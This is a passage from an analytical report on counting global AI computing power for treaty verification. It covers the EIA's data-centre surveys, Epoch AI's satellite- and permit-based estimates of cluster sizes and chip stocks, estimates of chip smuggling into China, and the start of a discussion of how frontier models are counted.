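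Legal trouble also stopped the cryptocurrency survey. The EIA had used an emergency procedure to skip public consultation. That procedure requires a likelihood of public harm, and the judge thought the EIA's evidence fell "far short". In a *Notice of Agreement* (2024) filed on 1 March, the EIA promised to destroy the data it had collected and to allow 60 days for comments on any new version. The miners' lawyer had told Rowe that Riot would welcome a survey that followed the normal process.

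That process is slow. Fortune's *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* (2024) reported that it could take a year or more. The EIA began its work on data centres in 2026 with its voluntary pilots, which its head told Kearney of Reuters would build up to a full survey. Phased pilots give officials time to test their questions and correct errors such as the 30-minute estimate before they reach court. But the EIA did not propose the compulsory version until 34 months after it first tried to survey the miners, and a population that doubles every year grows about sevenfold in that time.

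## Large computing clusters: how complete a count can be

While the EIA was working toward its survey, Epoch AI was compiling a public list of large AI data centres, though it had no power to make anyone answer its questions. By December 2026 the list had nearly a hundred sites, which Epoch AI estimates hold a little under half of the world's AI computing power.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

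An entry usually begins with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or somebody else's database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, which its researchers learned about from the New York Times. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's in a business park.

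From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers identify one by a combination of cooling units (boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof), a row of backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. Substations in China are often indoors, so the researchers look for the cables coming out.

Once Epoch AI has the location, it uses a series of images to date the land clearing, the roofs and the finished buildings. Local permits can add a lot of information. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a company normally needs an air-quality permit for them, which gives their number and capacity. Companies often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but this is becoming less true of the largest sites, so Epoch AI checks the generator capacity against other evidence.

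The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the power. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so a site can't run more chips than it can cool. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

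total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is the power that the servers and networking equipment draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value.

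The researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, at one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW.

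The last step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10^15).

The two overheads cover everything else in the servers, plus the equipment that connects them. For servers built around Nvidia's recent B200 chip, the overheads multiply to about 1.74.

Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, shows how to convert power into a chip count. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, some from direct reports and others from the cooling equipment or the chips. It settled on 147 MW. Dividing by 1.4 leaves about 105 MW for the IT equipment. Nvidia rates a B200 in these servers at up to 1,200 watts. With overheads, each chip needs about 2.1 kW, so a building can power about 50,000 of them. A B200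 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which makes roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents per building. Epoch AI gives 1.019 million for the whole site, about eight times as many.

Epoch AI believes its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 500 MW therefore probably has between about 360 and 700 MW. Its cooling model was almost exactly right in both cases where the researchers obtained a true cooling capacity. Where they had some other figure for comparison, the model gave between 77% and 118% of it. But they had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it may do worse at new sites. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can also cause large errors. The model at first gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, unrealistic for a building of its size, because the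 researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Errors in the number of chips can be larger. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are in a building, it infers them from what the owner had recently bought, assuming chips go into use about three months after sale.

### From 15% to 46%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the first version of the list in November 2025, with 13 sites, all in the United States, holding about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million worldwide, and Epoch AI estimated its coverage at about 15%. By 16 September 2026 the list had 86 sites and an estimated coverage of 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Inspectors beginning a search today could therefore start with the addresses of roughly half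 the world's AI computing power, up from about 15% a year ago.

Coverage has risen by only two points since September, but the world's stock of computing power was growing too. If that stock doubles every year, it grew by about 16% in those eleven weeks, and the computing power on the list had to grow by about 21% to produce the gain. A change that small could also come from revised estimates.

The interval matters more than the 46%. If coverage is 79%, 27 H100-equivalents are missing for every 100 on the list. If it is 30%, 233 are missing. Epoch AI can describe its listed sites quite well and still not know whether the rest of the world has about a quarter as much computing power as those sites or more than twice as much.

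Errors at individual sites explain little of this. If they were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the total for about a hundred sites would probably be right to within 10%, even though a few large sites dominate it. Errors that many sites share don't cancel. For example, if the overhead of 1.74 is too low for one company's servers, the count will be too high at every site where that company uses them.

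Most of the remaining doubt about coverage is probably in the denominator. Nobody has counted the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI divides by the total in its own database of chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the sales figures came from financial reports and analysts' estimates. When released in January 2026, the database covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It left out most of the dozen Chinese companies that ChinaTalk lists as selling chips of their own design, and a total that is too small overstates coverage.

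Coverage also depends on how many of the chips sold are in use. With a stock that doubles every year, each extra three months between sale and installation would mean that about 16% fewer of the chips sold so far were running. One extra three-month delay would therefore raise coverage from 46% to about 55% without anyone finding another site.

The two databases also partly depend on each other. Epoch AI bases its figure for the chips that Elon Musk's xAI owns on its analysis of xAI's data centres, and it bases its figure for Amazon partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centres. Epoch AI avoids using these figures when it infers what a site contains, but they can't provide an independent check on the list.

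### What the list leaves out

Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, and says that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Even a treaty with a fairly lenient limit of 10^27 FLOP would depend on finding these smaller sites, which Epoch AI covers worst. A cluster of 32,000 H100-equivalents could exceed that limit within a year and, with chips like those at Abilene, would need only about 26 MW of IT power.

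Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more now looks optimistic, because with the same chips a site that size needs only 8 MW. Each generation of chips fits more computing into the same building and power supply, so a site with a given amount of computing power is getting harder to spot.

Some large sites are also hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Until then, the buildings most likely to be missed belong to Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips, so the missing sites differ from the listed ones in more than size.

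Other gaps are deliberate. The list mostly excludes data centres that opened before 2024, so a company that refitted an older building with new chips might not appear on it. It also excludes planned sites where construction has not started. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make the list less American, but permits are harder to find in many countries and the list is still mostly American.

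*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiles details of 403 very large data centres operating in the United States between May 2024 and April 2025, several times as many sites as Epoch AI lists worldwide. Because the study was about electricity and carbon emissions, it included sites that mainly store data or run ordinary online services. Adding those sites to a list of places where a company could train a frontier model would not make that list more complete.

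Rental terms are often secret, so even the best possible entry for a rented site can be incomplete. OpenAI's use of Abilene is well known, but for other sites Epoch AI may know who owns the chips without knowing which developers use them or how much of the site each one has.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei is building a large campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Its chips, permits and substations all differ from those at the American sites Epoch AI used to develop its method. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the work from October 2023, when land clearing began after an official ceremony. The campus has three zones, one of which doesn't have enough cooling for AI chips.

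Seven high-resolution satellite images supplied much of the evidence. In June 2025 the first building looked finished, and some of its cooling fans showed the coloured smears that moving parts leave in such images, so Epoch AI counted it as running. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour above them, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI waited to count it. By May the crane had gone, the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August. The estimate rose with each building, from 19,000 H100-equivalents to 41,000 and then to 81,000, on 170 MW of IT power.

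The number of chips is less certain than the number of working buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the site uses two models of Huawei's Ascend chip, and it assumes that about 76% of the server racks are in use, the reported average for the whole development area. If these buildings were full, the estimate would be about 107,000 chips. If they held Nvidia chips like those at Abilene, 170 MW would be enough for about 210,000. Satellite images can't rule out either possibility.

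The table compares Horinger with four American sites, using Epoch AI's figures. The last column is calculated assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips run at half their top speed, and that they all work on the same training run.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Time for a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 | 11 days |
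| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | 12 days |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | 15 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | 16 days |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 150 days |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Even if the estimate for Horinger were half the true figure and the estimate for Colossus 2 were 1.4 times the true figure, Horinger would still have only about a fifth as much. The method is accurate enough to establish a gap that large, but not to establish that Colossus 2 is ahead of Abilene, since their estimates differ by only 9%.

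Nobody was hiding the Horinger site, and the local government announced in September that a fourth building there had passed a completion check. Allowing three months to install the servers, Epoch AI expects that building to start up around 22 December 2026 and bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents. The outcome will help show how well Epoch AI can date a Chinese building from public records, but it won't help estimate how many Chinese sites have no public records.

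Epoch AI's forecasts have been less reliable than its descriptions. In November 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but by December the figure on the list was 1.1 million.

### The official count

The EIA can ask the owners directly. For its pilots, EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked them about their energy sources, electricity use, cooling, site characteristics and "server metrics". The EIA (2026) told Senator Warren in a letter that the pilots had to be voluntary because of the kind of clearance it was using, which also let it avoid the long approval process a new survey normally needs.

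The full survey entered that process on 27 November 2026, with a notice in the Federal Register. Voltgrid News reports that Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, would be annual, starting in 2027 with figures for 2026, and that the 1 MW cut-off refers to a site's IT design capacity. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The EIA expects 1,400 responses, which would take 12,200 hours and cost $1,158,268, or about 8.7 hours and $830 each. This estimate is more cautious than the 30 minutes it once allowed for cryptocurrency miners. Even at 40 hours per response, the total cost would be about $5.3 million a year.

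The notice leaves open whether companies will have to answer and whether the form will cover AI chips, both of which matter for AI risk. The EIA had told the senators it was planning a compulsory survey, but the notice doesn't mention any obligation. It describes the subject only as energy use and related "physical and operational characteristics", without listing the questions.

Without a question about chips, the survey would measure computing power poorly. New Carlisle has more IT power than any other site on Epoch AI's list but less computing power than Abilene, because Amazon fills the site with its own chips. Per megawatt, Abilene has about 2.6 times as much computing power as Horinger. A question about the type and number of AI chips would add little to the form and remove most of this uncertainty, though companies would probably object to it more than to any question about electricity.

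The EIA defines a data centre broadly. Its definition covers separate buildings and clearly marked-off areas that house servers, as well as campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

However, almost no one would see the resulting list. Under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, the EIA would publish only totals, and individual answers could be used only for statistical purposes, so officials enforcing a limit on training could not use the survey to look up a site. According to Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, a bill that Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October would instead require the EIA to publish information about existing and planned data centres. Operators would have to disclose who owns each one and how much energy and water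 it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. If it passes, the bill could give outside researchers a list with names on it.

Power companies offer another way to count, since they know their largest customers. 商傳媒 reports that on 1 December Congress passed a bill requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which electric utilities already file every year. The EIA could then check data centres' own answers against the utilities' figures.

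Grid operators are also starting to keep registers. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes a plan by PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states. According to the National Law Review, PJM's board wanted a compulsory register of large customers whose power it could cut during shortages. On 9 October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of the plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission thought the power cuts intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. The new way of tracking large users survived, according to *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026), and utilities will have to report every customer that uses 50 MW or more. In this case, at least, it was easier to win approval for the count than for the power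 cuts it was meant to support.

PJM's register will include factories as well as data centres, and it won't cover Texas, where Epoch AI lists 14 sites, more than in any other state. The table compares the register and the EIA's survey with the treaty limits, assuming chips as efficient as Abilene's. The last row extends Scher and colleagues' calculation to a higher limit.

| Limit on a training run | Smallest cluster that could exceed it in a year | IT power needed | Large enough for Form EIA-872 (1 MW)? | Large enough for PJM's register (50 MW)? |
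|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 H100-equivalents | 0.03 MW | no | no |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | no | no |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 2.6 MW | yes | no |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | 26 MW | yes | no |
| 10^28 FLOP | 320,000 | 260 MW | yes | yes |

If every owner answered, the EIA's survey would therefore cover every American site relevant to a limit of 10^26 FLOP or more. Epoch AI would need years to match that coverage from satellite images, and might never manage it. But MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster that could exceed it would fit in an ordinary office building.

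### What a complete list would settle

A full list of sites would show who could run the largest training runs, and where. The five largest known sites, all in the United States, each have more than 600,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. They belong to SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI's list may be missing more than half of the world's computing power, but it is unlikely to be missing many sites that large, because they are the hardest to build unnoticed. For this question, the private list is already close to a census, so a compulsory count would add little.

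A current list would also give some warning of new sites. Among those that Epoch AI followed for its first version, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, so checks for new construction every few months would reveal a site of that size well before it opened. The EIA's survey would be much slower, because it collects figures for the previous year. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a year-old figure for the largest site would be too low by a factor of more than three.

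A list of large sites would be less useful to the treaty advisers who disagreed about ten unannounced sites, because those sites would presumably be smaller than Colossus 2 and might be in countries where neither the EIA nor an American grid operator can request data. Its usefulness to them depends on how well it covers sites between about 10 and 100 MW, where the private list is weakest and the official one includes only the United States.

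A developer might also spread one training run across several sites. Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre if they are close together, usually within about 10 km, whether or not a network connects them. One entry could contain several separate clusters, and two entries could be parts of the same cluster. To work out the largest run a company could attempt, a government would need to know about the underground links between the company's sites.

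A census would only partly improve forecasts of electricity use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3% across scenarios. It starts from planned shipments of equipment and models how much power the equipment will use. A census could show whether the model is right about 2026, but much of the range depends on how many chips companies will buy over the next four years.

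A complete list of clusters would also not show how the chips are used. From above, a site training one model looks much the same as a site running finished models for millions of customers, and a site might switch between the two from week to week.

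## Chip stockpiles: who holds how many

Analysts can also count chips by estimating how many each maker has sold and then tracing who bought them and where they went. Sales are fairly easy to estimate, because few companies make AI chips and most of them publish accounts. Tracing the chips is harder, especially to China, because American export controls give buyers and sellers a reason to hide them.

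### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind its coverage estimates for data centres, goes back to 2022. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the basic calculation is

number of chips = (revenue from AI computing hardware × share earned by that type of chip) / average price.

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, and its comments to investors give a good idea of how much comes from each generation of chips. Chip prices come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI estimated that by October 2025 Nvidia had earned about $126 billion from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), excluding versions for China. At $30,000 each, that is 4.2 million chips, but at $25,000 it would be about 5 million.

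Nvidia has also disclosed round totals of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation, both outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, the model's total computing power was about 7% below the total implied by Nvidia's figures. This check is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI took the disclosure into account when it set its Hopper prices.

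Epoch AI has less evidence on the other makers. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates their number from Broadcom's revenue and the probable cost of the parts. It combines other analysts' estimates for Huawei, and it is least confident in its figures for Amazon. The top of a typical 90% interval in the database is about twice the bottom.

The world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk used dates from around the start of 2026 and is already well out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, a rate that would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of 2026. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips. The totals include chips still waiting to be installed and some that have since worn out, but most of the stock is so new that the worn-out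 chips make little difference.

### Owners, places and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI therefore separately estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, and describes this estimate in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

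Customs records help show which country the chips are in. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory, so analysts can follow shipments from there. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The 72% is close to the 71% above, but it measures where chips are rather than who owns them, so a chip that Microsoft owns in Ireland counts toward the five companies' share but not the American one.

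The American share of the world's AI computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

### China's four sources

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, with its 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, is the sum of four parts.

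| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | press reports, court cases and simulation |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | company reports and analysts' estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | known projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

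ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal imports, which include about 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought before the United States banned the chip's export in April 2025. Chips made in China add computing power equivalent to 904,000 H100s. Huawei made about 700,000 of that total, and nine smaller companies made the rest. Much of the uncertainty in the domestic figure is about how fast Huawei's chips are.

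The estimate for rented chips, which ChinaTalk calls "the mother of all uncertainties", comes from a simulation. It draws a size for each known project from a plausible range, then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered projects. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance.

The interval for the total matches the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends. If the errors are unrelated, this interval is too wide, because all four parts would rarely be near their lowest or highest values together. Treating the errors as independent would give roughly 2.2 to 4.1 million.

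The first three parts, the chips physically in China, total about 1.8 million, or 9% of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's import data give a similar share, 10%, but the two estimates are not independent because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. An official Chinese figure may be a better check. A reader of the article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops (1.59 × 10^21 operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

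ChinaTalk's other estimate, which Nick Corvino based on what Chinese companies need, came to almost the same total. The two writers worked separately and compared notes only after finishing, so neither could adjust his figure to match. But if the second estimate has errors about as large as the first, two independent estimates would fall within 5% of each other only about one time in ten. The close match could be due to luck or to background figures that both writers took from the same published research.

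Another difference is that Corvino estimated the computing power in use, while the supply-side count includes chips that are idle, broken or still in boxes. If both estimates are right, China has almost no unused chips, which seems unlikely because Nvidia doesn't service large clusters of smuggled chips. The agreement between the estimates makes a total of 10 million look implausible but does little to distinguish 2 million from 3.5 million. ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

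Since then, a large stock has built up that doesn't fit any of the four parts. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s to meet Chinese demand by early March 2026, then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November. At one H100-equivalent each, they exceed all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count, which left out pending H200 orders. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing has not let most of these chips into the mainland. Including them would raise the 2.8 million by about a fifth.

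### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on which smugglers have been caught. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) of about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. For 2025, it ran its own simulation, which gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. Then American prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In response, ChinaTalk raised the lower end of its assumptions, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000.

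Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives two estimates of the total number of chips smuggled into China through 2025. The first is based on how chips leave legal supply chains, and the second on the market for them inside China. Every successfully smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should be similar.

Epoch AI listed cases of alleged chip diversion to China from indictments and investigative journalism. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000. The smallest case is a college student with six chips. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000, with a 90% interval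 of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that width comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI used a median of about 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

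If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the listed cases reached China and those cases are 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If they are 25%, the total is 600,000, and if they are 10%, it is 1.5 million. Changing the detection rate alone therefore reproduces almost the whole interval, and there is little direct evidence about the rate.

For its estimate based on resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumed each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher limit while the H20 ban increased demand, and that vendors and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips. The resulting median was 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3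 million.

Epoch AI then averaged simulated values from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion. The median of these averages is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is above the midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000 because both distributions have a long tail of high values, which pulls the averages up.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Some of the evidence overlaps, as five small cases are on both lists, and the $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times reported during the H20 ban may include some of the Supermicro chips. But the main unknown is the detection rate in one estimate and the vendors' sales in the other, so averaging them probably does add information.

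Epoch AI's median is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, though each median is well inside the other's interval. The estimated numbers of chips are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are new and powerful, while ChinaTalk assumed fewer were. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used a version of their vendor model.

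### Gaps in the trade records

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia. At the Supermicro case's price per unit of computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

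Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that China records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it sent them. A server made in Malaysia and sold legally through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures as Malaysian and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. The same rule can hide smuggling, because a server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia would appear in China's figures as Taiwanese. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues think many of the shipments contain AI chips because the average declared value of servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia is between $350,000 and $450,000.

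They find at least about $11 billion of suspect trade in the public statistics for 2026 alone. They also write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, and say, based on its data, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were H100s, or 1.9 million if they were as efficient as those at Abilene. Both figures are far above Epoch AI's median estimate, which only runs through the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, much of the smuggling may have happened since then.

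Counting smuggled chips case by case finds far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months, and it identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume. Smugglers can also mislabel their cargo. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the sender had declared the servers as electric components, so the shipment might never have appeared in the server statistics.

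### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

These totals are in H100-equivalents, which don't account for a chip's memory. When a trained model answers questions, moving data to and from memory often takes more time than the arithmetic. IFP gives the example of the H100 and the H200, which contain the same logic chip. The H200 has more and better memory and runs trained models faster, but each counts as one H100-equivalent.

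China's total depends heavily on the unit, because its 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each H20 counted as a full H100 for running finished models, in line with ChinaTalk's view of the chip, China's total for that purpose would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. China's share of the world total would grow by less, because many newer chips also have much better memory and counting them the same way would raise the world total too.

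In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which measures capacity to run trained models and also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A government that wants to limit large training runs can probably keep using H100-equivalents. One worried about how many AI agents a rival could run at once needs something like the new index, and would need to know the model of each chip as well as the number.

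### Records that already exist

Companies already have much of the data a census would collect. Nvidia and AMD know what they sold to China legally, Chinese manufacturers know what they made, and cloud companies know which customers rent their chips. But for smuggled chips, a server manufacturer may know only the first buyer.

Nvidia has carried out something like a small census. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are the Megaspeed entry in Epoch AI's list. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company, on 23 November 2026. Rhodium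 Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says reports suggest the department had delayed that step for months.

Governments have begun to require more of these records. In 2025, Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips. An American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Sales to qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the second requirement, but the exporter has to report them.

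The licence applications and reports could give BIS, the agency that wrote to AI developers in 2024, a partial list of who holds chips in those five countries and which data centres serve Chinese customers. The list would depend on what counts as "significant", and it would miss anyone who breaks the rule. It may also miss sites in the United States, because BIS (2026) describes the target as data centres in third countries. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

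According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the rule relies on paperwork and does not require chips to report their location. A licence shows where a chip was supposed to go. Checking whether it is still there a year later requires a visit, like Nvidia's to Megaspeed, or a signal from the chip that its owner can't easily fake.

The rule is already affecting the overseas chip rentals it would help to count. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. ChinaTalk's figure of about a million H100-equivalents rented abroad may therefore soon be too high.

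Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against remote renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 export licences, would raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027 from 6 to 12. Officials would have trouble confirming that from public estimates, because the change would leave China with half the computing power it would otherwise have, while the top of ChinaTalk's interval is 2.7 times the bottom. Repeating the same method each year would help, because some of its errors would cancel, but errors in the smuggling estimates might not, since stricter enforcement also changes how many smugglers get caught.

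## Frontier models: how many exist, and who runs them

Anyone listing the world's frontier models first has to decide what counts as one model. Unlike a chip, a model is a file, made up mostly of numbers called parameters, and its developer can copy it in minutes, change it slightly and sell the result under a new name.

### What counts as one model

Developers first train a base model, which takes a lot of time and money. They train it further to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse dangerous requests, then release one or more versions and keep others for internal use. If they publish the parameters, other people can run their own copies and train modified versions.

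Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest are from about the middle of 2025. Eight of the listed models are from OpenAI, and the table shows how that number changes with the counting rule.

| Rule | OpenAI models that count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate above 10^26 FLOP | none | 0 |
| Best estimate above 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 4 |
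| Probably above 10^25 FLOP, one entry per base model | the four above, GPT-4.1 and the video model Sora | 6 |
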